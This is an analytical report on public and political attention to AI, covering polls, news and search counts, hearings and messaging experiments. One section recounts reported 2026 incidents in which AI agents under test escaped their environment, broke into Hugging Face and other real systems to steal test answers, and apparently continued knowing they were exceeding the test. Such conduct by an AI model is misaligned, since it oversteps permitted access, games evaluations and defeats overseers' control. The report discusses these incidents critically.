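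Surveys by Ipsos, another polling company, are better evidence of hope. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2025 republished Ipsos figures showing that 83% of respondents in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, and in poorer countries its respondents are more urban and better educated than the population, which probably makes these countries look somewhat keener on AI than they are. But that bias is unlikely to account for a gap of about 40 points.

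People are also both hopeful and worried about AI more often than a single question suggests. Across 32 countries, Ipsos (2026) found that 52% of people under 35 were nervous about AI and 56% were excited about it, so some must have been both. Ipsos also found that attitudes had jumped between 2022 and 2023 and changed little since, as in Pew's American figures.

Pew's newest international survey covered 37 countries. Lippert (2026) reported in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries and growing in some places. South Korea is rich but showed little concern in 2025, so wealth can't be the whole explanation. People may judge AI by what they think their own economy will gain from it.

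The national differences matter for the G20 agreement that Andy Burnham wants, because India and China could each block it. Their leaders will face less pressure from worried citizens than an American president does. An agreement is still possible, since the Chinese government in particular makes rules without waiting for the public to demand them.

No country seems to put AI first. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each of 107 countries what their country's most important problem was (Axios, *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's*, 2026). The most common answers were the economy, work, governance and safety (Gallup, *The World's Most Important Problem*, 2026). The United States was one of only nine countries where politics came first.

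### How few Americans name AI

Gallup's monthly open-ended question is the best long-running measure of salience in the United States. Its closest category to AI is "advancement of computers/technology", which, judging by its name, could also include complaints about phones. An answer that AI is taking people's jobs might be counted under unemployment.

Gallup found that 1% of respondents gave an answer in the technology category in December 2025, in April 2026, and from August to October 2026. The share was below 0.5% in November 2025, from January to March 2026, and from May to July 2026. The figures for November to March come from a table that Gallup (2026) published in May.

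It is tempting to read the three readings of 1% as the start of a rise, but they are very weak evidence of one. For a simple random sample, the standard error of a percentage is

√(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the share who give an answer and n is the number of people in the sample. With p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this comes to about 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, so a reading of 1% is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%. Real polls are somewhat less precise, because pollsters have to weight their samples to match the population.

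Rounding makes this worse because a single respondent can change the published figure. If four people in a sample of 1,000 mention technology, the share is 0.4% and Gallup prints an asterisk, but if five do, the share is 0.5% and Gallup prints 1%. If the true share had been exactly 0.5% all year, Gallup would have printed 1% in about 56% of months by chance alone, and any three consecutive months would have had about a one-in-six chance of all showing 1%.

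Combining months helps, but the rounded figures still don't show whether the rise is real. They are consistent with about 30 people mentioning technology over the three later months and only six over the three earlier ones, which would almost certainly be a real rise. They are also consistent with 15 and 12, a difference that could easily be chance. A jump from 1% to 3% in one month would be convincing with samples of this size, but a jump from 1% to 2% would fall just short of the usual standard of significance.

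In either case, AI was far from the top. In September, 30% of respondents named the government or poor leadership, and 10% named immigration. But the environment also drew only 1%, though it has had a federal agency and a large body of law for half a century. The government can therefore do a good deal about a problem that few people name in Gallup's poll. Respondents may name several problems, but in July their answers added up to just 133%, or about four answers for every three people, according to Gallup.

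Pew got a similar result that month with a different open-ended question. It asked 2,779 registered voters which one issue they would most like to hear their congressional candidates talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) lists every topic that at least 4% of voters named. The economy came first with 29%, and Trump and foreign policy made the list with 4% each, but AI did not.

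Pollsters get much larger numbers when they let people rate each issue separately. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that in October, 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. These ratings are closer to a measure of concern, because a respondent can call every issue on the list very important.

### Ranking issues by forced choice

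Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, uses a method between these extremes called forced-choice ranking. Each respondent sees a small set of issues, often only two, and must choose the more important one. Over thousands of interviews, every issue is compared with the others many times, and the firm ranks the issues by how often each was chosen. In January 2026, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues but had gained more importance over the previous year than any other, according to the firm's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*.

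One method shows AI rising and the other barely detects it because they measure different things. If every voter ranked AI fifth in importance among the 39 issues, they would choose it over 34 of the other 38 in a forced choice, and it would finish near the top. But nobody would name it to Gallup if Gallup recorded only each voter's main problem. Forced choice is therefore much better at detecting an issue that is gaining importance, while Gallup's question is better at showing whether people now raise it themselves.

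Forced choice also has weaknesses. It makes people compare issues they may never have thought about, and the resulting ranking doesn't show how strongly they feel. An issue can also move up because concern about others has fallen. Issues near the bottom have the most room to rise, so AI can be the fastest-rising issue and still rank 29th of 39. Blue Rose's slides do not give the question's wording or the share of comparisons that AI won, so outsiders can't tell how large the rise was.

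The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, attacked the whole survey in *Polling as Propaganda*, calling it a Democratic messaging document because its last part tests which political videos increase support for Democrats. ITIF also objected to questions that make people choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit while eliminating jobs. Most people offered that choice will side with the workers, whatever they think about AI policy.

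This is a fair criticism of the questions about policy. ITIF is less convincing when it accuses Blue Rose of priming respondents with talk of a "rigged" economy, because Blue Rose asked about rigging in a December 2025 survey and the AI questions come from separate surveys in January and March. ITIF also does not address the ranking, where a partisan motive is harder to see. A firm that wanted to convince Democrats to campaign on AI would be unlikely to invent a ranking as low as 29th, though it did have a reason to draw attention to the rise.

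Blue Rose's own results are better evidence of how much wording matters. In March, 56% of respondents were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about such a job loss for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, since it includes job losses caused by AI, so mentioning AI seems to have made some people more anxious. Likewise, 44% were optimistic about the "future development" of AI, but 18% were optimistic about its "long-term impact" on society. Blue Rose's finding that most respondents expect AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful is therefore believable, but the exact figure of 69% deserves little weight.

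### The November 2026 midterms

An election is a harder test of salience than a poll, because voters must choose between whole candidates rather than judge each issue separately. AI counted for little in the midterms of 3 November 2026. *Factbox-Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,765 adults, taken in the days before the election, in which 48% of registered voters named the cost of living as their top issue. Respondents to another survey, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, also ranked the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026).

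A Republican pollster found that AI drove 1% of votes. Republicans have some interest in playing down an issue on which most voters want more regulation than Trump does, but the figure is in line with what independent pollsters found before the election. Exit polls, which are surveys of people leaving polling stations, are less useful here because they usually offer voters a short list of issues and don't measure concern about topics left off it.

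Even if the 1% is right, it measures how many votes AI decided, and AI could decide a vote only where the voter saw a difference between the candidates on the issue. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI. That was by far the highest share among the twelve policy areas that Daniller and colleagues listed, followed by 33% for the budget deficit. A voter who is very worried about AI but sees no difference between the parties on it will vote on something else. The Democrats' victory therefore hardly reflected voters' views on AI, and either party could still try to win over worried voters by taking a clear position.

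The results were very different where data centres themselves were on the ballot. By CNBC's count, as reported by Political Wire, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres. They voted against the data centres in every case except Harwood, North Dakota.

These votes are poor evidence of fear about AI risk. Opponents mostly talk about electricity bills, water and air pollution, according to the news site Capital B. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of those, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so its poll could not have identified people who objected to AI itself.

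Annenberg's figures are more helpful, because they cover opinions of AI and of data centres in the same sample. Heavy users of AI were far less pessimistic about it than people who never used it, but 60% of the heavy users opposed a local data centre, compared with 64% of non-users. That gap would be much wider if fear of AI were the main cause of opposition. Opposition among all adults also rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys, far more than the margin of error, while pessimism about AI did not rise. Something other than general worry about AI must have caused most of that increase.

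Some evidence supports the other side. Adults under 30 are more pessimistic about AI than those over 65, and more of them oppose data centres (70% compared with 57%). People who dislike AI may also talk about water because a town council can act on water but not on superintelligence. For many of them, a local measure had been the only chance to vote on anything connected with AI.

The 41 places were not typical of the country either, because measures get on the ballot mainly where people have already organised. The national polls suggest that a nationwide vote would have gone the same way by a smaller margin. These voters were also turning down the tax revenue and at least some jobs that a data centre brings.

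A politician could reasonably conclude that voters will punish anyone who lets an AI company raise their bills, but not that the same voters are demanding tests of frontier models. A developer can satisfy these voters by moving its data centre to the next county, which does nothing to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

### What congressional staff expected

Legislators learn about public opinion partly through their staff. In April 2026, the news outlet Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that 6% chose AI and data centres (7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff), while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living and 74% chose the economy.

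The staff were right about AI, which was not among voters' top three issues in Gallup's October survey, but they did less well on other subjects. Only 20% of Republican staff expected healthcare to be in the top three, and only 23% of all staff chose national security or foreign policy, though healthcare and the Iran war both made the top three. So the staff were not well informed about every issue, and they may have left AI out because they rarely heard about it from constituents.

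Punchbowl offered AI and data centres as a single option, so some of the 6% who chose it may have been thinking of electricity bills. Staff answered before the summer's break-ins and the shutdown of Anthropic's models, so some might answer differently now.

The question was about voters' priorities, not the staff's own, so a staffer who privately feared loss of control over AI, but had read polls showing that voters gave it low priority, would have been right to leave it off the list. The answers are still useful, because an adviser who believes that voters don't care about AI will rarely tell a legislator to spend a week on it.

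## Counts of attention before and after particular events

Counts of news articles, web searches and mentions of AI in parliaments give a more continuous record of attention than polls taken months apart, which makes it easier to tell whether a particular event changed what people pay attention to. The counts also don't depend on how a survey question is worded, and some go back to years when pollsters rarely asked about AI.

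These counts measure the attention of different people. News articles mostly reflect the choices of editors, searches reflect what people wanted to look up, and parliamentary records reflect what legislators chose to raise. All of them also rise when AI of any kind becomes more important. The number of articles about AI risk is

R = A × s,

where A is the number of articles about AI and s is the share of them that deal with risk. If A grows sixfold and s stays the same, R also grows sixfold, although journalists are no more interested in the dangers than before. A count is therefore much more useful if it reports s separately.

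### Thirty years of the New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) tracks New York Times coverage of AI from January 1986 to May 2016. Fast and Horvitz collected the more than three million articles the newspaper published in that period and extracted every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each of the roughly 8,000 paragraphs and marked how relevant it was to AI, how optimistic it was, and which of a list of hopes and fears it expressed.

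AI's share of the newspaper's articles fell after 1987, when the industry had failed to keep its promises, and was lowest in 1995. It rose steeply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled after the 1980s. Growth in AI news can't explain this increase, because the figure is a share of AI articles.

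However, the tripling is based on only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if even one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs were wrongly included. They also gave the workers "Skynet" and *Ex Machina* as examples of loss of control, so some of the 231 mentions may have come from articles about films. They found a similar rise in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015, which makes it less likely that the trend was limited to one newspaper. But they trained the program that sorted the posts on the same workers' labels, so it could have repeated the workers' mistakes.

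Fast and Horvitz did not know what caused the rise in 2009. They noted that it followed advances in deep learning, the method behind most current AI, and a front-page story about a meeting of AI scientists at Asilomar in California, which was part of a study Horvitz had co-chaired. These two plausible causes occurred at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate, and this is also the main difficulty with every later event.

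### News after ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the clearest case of an event raising attention to AI. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) searched 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites for the six months before and after the release. The average number of articles about AI rose from 132 a month to 842. They then used a program to label the sentences about AI by the kind of situation described. The share of articles with at least one label connected with danger, such as warnings, risks, weapons or crime, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

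Articles with danger language therefore increased from about 50 a month to about 377, or 7.6 times. AI news as a whole grew 6.4 times and the share with danger language only 1.2 times, so most of the increase came from the growth in AI news. Part of the rise in the share came from articles mentioning AI more often, an average of 11.8 times after the release compared with 8.8 before, which gave each article more chances to include danger language. But danger labels also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all labels, which longer discussions of AI would not explain.

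The content of the danger sentences changed more than their number. Two people each read 400 of them and judged whether AI was causing the danger, helping against it or doing neither. They judged AI to be the cause in about a third of the sentences from before the release and about two-thirds of those from after it. Much of the change came from sentences about particular uses of AI, such as fraud, but references to unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled.

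The effect of the spring 2023 letters is hard to isolate in these data. The data end on 31 May, one day after the extinction statement appeared, so that statement can hardly have affected the results. The pause letter came out in March and may have contributed to the tripling in the frequency of "warning" language. But Ryazanov and colleagues compared two six-month periods, the second of which began with ChatGPT's release, so their comparison can't separate the letter's effect from ChatGPT's.

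Other studies suggest that loss of control remained a small part of the news. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports that in Sweden, articles about short-term risks increased most after ChatGPT's release, while articles about long-term risks increased only modestly. Most of the articles made no central argument about risk, and only 11 were mainly about long-term risk.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to classify the harms reported in articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Among the American articles that reported a harm, 37% covered social, economic or environmental harms, 31% covered misuse, and 20% covered failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves. That last group includes chatbots with weak safeguards as well as loss of control, so the share about loss of control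 is probably well below 20%. The sample is also incomplete, because Allaham and colleagues could download fewer than a fifth of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls.

Changes in vocabulary can distort all of these counts. Ryazanov and colleagues found 209 articles that mentioned ChatGPT but not AI. A journalist in 2026 can write about "agents" or "Claude" without using any of the words that Fast and Horvitz searched for. Keeping the old word list would therefore miss some articles, but updating it might make coverage appear to rise when it hadn't.

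### Searches

Web searches are a closer measure of what the public wants to know. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the two texts of 2023 and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

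Trippenbach and colleagues mostly work for organisations that want the public to demand AI rules, and they use these data to argue for campaigns about children and jobs. Google's public figures are relative, so a rare phrase looks flat beside a popular one. A worried person might also never search for "AI extinction". Still, if the letters had frightened a large part of the public, some lasting increase should be visible.

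The suicide reports seem to have influenced legislators too. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the reports led American lawmakers and regulators to scrutinize companion chatbots more closely, and in October California enacted a law on these chatbots. Less than two months is little time to write and pass a law, so a draft probably existed already, as Kingdon would expect.

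Search figures can also jump for no apparent reason. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Google interest in "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks and fell back on 2 August. A European consultation on high-risk AI, which someone suggested as the cause, opened a day after the jump and doesn't explain the sudden drop. The abrupt rise and fall look more like the result of automated searches, or a change in how Google counts, than of sudden changes in public concern. If an advertising campaign had started on 5 June, it could have been wrongly credited with the rise.

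### Parliaments and Congress

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024. That was 21% more than in 2023 and over nine times as many as in 2016. A mention could be a warning about extinction or a request for a data centre, so these figures measure attention to AI in general.

The 2026 edition counted 18 witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Congress thus reacted strongly in 2023, the year when ChatGPT spread and the letters appeared. The number of witnesses in 2025 was somewhat lower, but still more than five times the 2022 number.

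Little of this was clearly about the more extreme AI risks. Between 2017 and 2025, 113 witnesses testified on general AI governance and 74 on national security, and none of the twelve subject categories covers loss of control. Companies supplied 13% of the witnesses in the Congress of 2017–18 and 37% in the current one, while the share from universities fell from 26% to 15%. More hearings also gave the industry more opportunities to make its case.

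*What Washington Says About AGI*, an analysis published in January 2026, used a language model to score legislators' public statements. It concluded that roughly 20 of the 535 voting members of Congress took seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people). This count is a rough baseline for legislators' views, but it misses members who are worried and have not said so publicly.

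### The restricted model of April 2026

None of these counts of news, searches or hearings extends to the spring of 2026. The evidence on the two most recent events is mainly individual reactions, which are weaker than counts because anyone who looks for reactions to an event will find some.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Senator Josh Hawley responded, "It's here", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). On 16 April, members of a congressional subcommittee took turns describing their anxieties about AI, and the discussion became existential, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article republished by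 Rep. Min's office.

Both reactions are hard to attribute to Mythos. Hawley was already sponsoring a bill on testing advanced AI. The worries at the roundtable included pornographic images and the risk that civil servants might put sensitive data into chatbots, neither of which has anything to do with a model's hacking skills. Too few people named technology to Gallup that spring for its figures to show whether Mythos affected the public.

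### From the break-ins to the September declaration

The events of that summer were more serious, because AI models had entered other organisations' computers. OpenAI had been testing models' hacking skills in what it believed was a closed environment. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test.

Other companies then looked through their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The models were told that the setting was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta found similar behaviour by its own models, and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026) reported the same of Google's. Anthropic's *Investigating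 unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described further unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies.

The path from the first break-in to the leaders' *Call for Control* had these steps:

1. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, an issue of its newsletter.
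2. In August many members of Congress, led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic for details. Two others introduced the "kill switch" bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* presents all of this as a response to the break-ins.
3. By 1 September OpenAI had published reports on the attack, and journalists were asking what was missing from them.
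4. On 21 September the UN's scientific panel warned about failing safeguards. Aguirre links this warning to the Hugging Face attack.
5. The same day, the leaders wrote in the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland that AI systems had recently been "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems".

The whole sequence took 67 days. The last link is the strongest, because the leaders cited the break-ins as a reason, although they did not name Hugging Face or any other company. The link between the second and fourth steps is the weakest, because these documents contain no sign that the letters from Congress influenced anyone at the UN. The news probably reached American legislators and foreign governments separately.

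### What else could explain the timing?

The UN calendar is one possible explanation, because the General Assembly opens every September and governments save announcements for it. The Assembly had also approved the scientific panel in August 2025, long before the break-ins, so the panel would have reported eventually even without them.

Warnings from inside the industry may also have drawn attention. On 5 June, six weeks before Hugging Face's announcement, Fortune reported that Anthropic expected AI to be able to build itself soon and had urged a global pause. The leaders mentioned the warnings of scientists and executives as well as the break-ins. The July newsletter that covered the attack also covered an open letter on the pace of AI development and nationwide protests against data centres.

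Just as much happened in September. One Anthropic employee said AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, and Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and contacted a number of congressional offices on 9 September to urge action. Some of these warnings were reactions to the break-ins, so the explanations overlap.

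The break-ins probably explain the declaration's wording better than they explain why it was written at all. In June, the leaders would have had much less reason to write about AI systems entering real computers. But they could have asked for testing, common standards and a new institution at any General Assembly since 2023. Drafts from before 16 July would help to test this, particularly if they already contained the same three requests.

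The number of incidents is also a poor guide to how dangerous AI had become that summer. Companies found older cases because the Hugging Face attack prompted them to look, so the disclosures may have clustered even if the break-ins did not. The OECD's incident monitor is compiled from news reports, and its entry *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the attack to 22 July, six days after Hugging Face announced it. If journalists become more interested in AI accidents, such a tracker will record more of them, so a chart of incidents against news coverage will partly compare two measures of news coverage.

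### Did the break-ins move leaders more than the public?

The claim that warning shots change minds is true by definition, because a warning shot is an incident alarming enough to change minds. A testable claim would specify a kind of incident in advance, such as an AI system breaking into an outside company, and predict that leaders will then do something they had previously refused to do.

The available evidence suggests some leaders shifted on AI more than the public did. After the break-ins, the share of Americans who named technology to Gallup stayed at 1% or less. In those months, legislators introduced the "kill switch" bill, 22 political leaders signed the September call, and Andy Burnham said he had thought again about AI.

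But this comparison is unfair to the public, because Gallup's question measures salience and a signature does not. A fairer test would measure both groups' attention in similar ways before and after an event. Leaders speak at the General Assembly every September, so researchers could compare the share of speeches that warned about loss of control in 2025 and 2026. They could then compare that change with the change in a poll that asked the same people about loss of control in both years. A steep rise among leaders, with little change among the public, would support the idea. The evidence would be stronger if the same leaders then accepted burdensome rules.

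Donald Trump's government, which has more power over the companies involved than any other, rejected global governance of AI both in February, before the break-ins, and in September, after them. This is evidence against a general effect.

Some critics think the reaction was excessive. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents, which followed a logical route to an outside server, and that observers panicked because they believed the industry's claims about how powerful its products are. Poor restrictions were certainly part of the problem. But according to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI's researchers also said in August that some agents had apparently recognised that they were going beyond the test and carried on, which makes the behaviour harder to dismiss as just a configuration mistake.

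Outsiders can't fully settle this dispute. OpenAI gave two research groups, METR and Redwood, only six days on site, did not let them use the model mainly responsible, and had not kept about 10% of the agents' logs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Leaders react to what they believe happened, so the break-ins could have moved them even if Higgins is right. But if his view spreads, leaders may be slower to believe the next report.

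### The curves and Downs's stages

The years up to 2022 look like Downs's pre-problem stage, with worried experts and little news about loss of control. His second stage, alarmed discovery, would then be 2023, when coverage and congressional hearings both jumped. Journalists and legislators went through something like that stage, but most of the public did not. Searches for extinction hardly moved, and almost nobody named AI to Gallup.

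The decline is also only partial. Congress heard fewer witnesses on AI in 2025 than in 2023, but the number stayed well above its level before the peak, and mentions of AI in the world's parliaments were still rising in 2024. This pattern is closer to what Peters and Hogwood found for government organisations, which stayed more active after a peak than before it. The break-ins of 2026 then caused new alarm.

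It is too early to say how long this round of attention will last. CBS News published *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* in September, and ABC News published *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) on September 30, ten weeks after OpenAI's admission. But companies kept disclosing new cases during those weeks, so the coverage doesn't show how long a single incident holds attention. A count from several months without a new incident would be much better evidence, especially if governments were by then proposing limits that users and investors would notice.

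## Experiments on which messages change minds

Polls and counts of attention rarely show what changed people's minds about AI, because several possible causes occur at the same time. In an experiment, the researcher decides who sees which message.

A survey experiment randomly assigns each participant to a group. One group might read a warning about extinction and another a story about job losses, while a control group reads nothing or something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions, and the estimated effect of a message is

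average answer in the message group − average answer in the control group.

Because the assignment is random, the groups differ beforehand only by chance, even in traits the researchers didn't measure, and these differences shrink as the groups grow. If each group has 750 people and their answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, chance alone will produce a gap of more than 0.1 points only about one time in twenty. A gap of 0.3 points is therefore very probably due to the message.

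The setting is artificial, though. Participants usually read the message because someone is paying them, and no opponent answers it.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Kayser-Bril argued that the AI industry talks about extinction to draw attention away from the harm it is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts individuals in this way. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times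 so that the tone stayed the same.

The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines in points. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
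| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

On the five-point scale, the headlines had a modest effect, about the same as moving one person in four up by one point. The evidence for an effect was weaker on the ten-point scale. The correction for multiple tests matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would have been statistically significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

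If extinction talk distracted people from present harms, the figures in the last four rows should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The third study, which was larger, found a small effect in the opposite direction. But half the participants in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American, so a distraction effect in Britain is still possible. People in all groups still thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

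This is good evidence that one worry doesn't simply replace another in people's minds, but much weaker evidence about governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Unlike a survey respondent, who can worry about two things at once, a legislature that holds a hearing on extinction has less time for one on discrimination.

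### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he had co-written. After his 13-minute talk, Greg Kestin of the physics department raised counterarguments in a conversation with him, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave to the same survey questions before and after the event. The study had no control group.

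The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. This jump overstates the change, because people chose among seven ranges and the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer afterwards, six gave a lower one and 54 did not change. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority started at 93%, which left little room for persuasion, and rose to 96%.

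Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard or read a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. That may mean the experts had already heard the arguments, but ten people are too few to say. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when the discussion might have changed how well informed people felt.

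The audience was unusual even before the talk. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. The Harvard respondents were asked to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers, but self-selection probably explains most of the gap, since these people chose to attend a talk about a book with that title. A talk that persuades them might bore or annoy others. Forty people completed only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who stayed for the second.

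The lack of a control group is the more serious problem. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times as likely if people tended to move upward as they would be if people were equally likely to move up or down. This makes chance a poor explanation, but it doesn't show that the arguments caused the change. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer they think he wants, even anonymously. The organisers could have allocated seats by lottery and, on the same evening, surveyed the people who didn't get one. A second survey a month later would have shown whether the change lasted.

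The same weakness affects *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot in which 79% of participants said they had become more concerned after about three minutes with material on catastrophic AI risks. The result is even less reliable because participants judged for themselves whether their concern had increased. CAST's *How the People's Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026) shows how selection can distort such results even within an audience. At British screenings of a film about climate and nature, 59% of people surveyed within 80 minutes of the start intended to contact a politician, compared with 74% of those surveyed after more than two hours. The discussion may have persuaded some people, but those who stayed for two hours were also likely to have been the keenest to begin with.

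### Comparing harms and messengers

Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. On average, messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

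The messages were compared fairly, but there was no control group and participants weren't asked to do anything. The method ranks messages without showing whether any of them work. All of the messages might influence many people, or hardly any. The method also relies on people to predict what would persuade them.

A British trial came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes how Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms in March 2026. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines all the groups, so it doesn't show which harm produced the most signatures. In the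 trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But anger wasn't randomly assigned, so people already inclined to act may have been quicker to anger.

Job losses ranked first in one study and well behind the environment in the other, but the studies covered different countries and used different measures. Worry about jobs also may not lead to political demands. Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people often saw retraining as their own responsibility. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. The earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.

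Pro-AI messages also seem to work better when they are concrete. The consultancy Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) reports a randomised test on 2,004 British adults in which messages about shorter health-service waiting times persuaded people more than grand visions of a transformed society.

There is less evidence on support for a pause. In an experiment on 1,200 Americans, a frightening message about existential risk raised perceived risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause, while a hopeful message raised support for regulation in general the most. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) reports that more people supported a pause than opposed it however the question was framed, so people may not need much persuading to say they support one.

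The evidence on messengers comes mainly from focus groups. To find a persuasive case for AI rules, the research firm Engagious tested scripts in July and August 2026 on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions with dials as they listened. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August the firm replaced their warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of, and catastrophic risks then seemed plausible to them.

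The finding suggests that an event can persuade people who distrust the executives. But Engagious also made other changes to the script, including an open admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and did not randomly assign participants to the two rounds. The groups did not compare executives with scientists, politicians or clergy, so they can't show whether Pope Leo XIV would convince the conservatives unmoved by Altman. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

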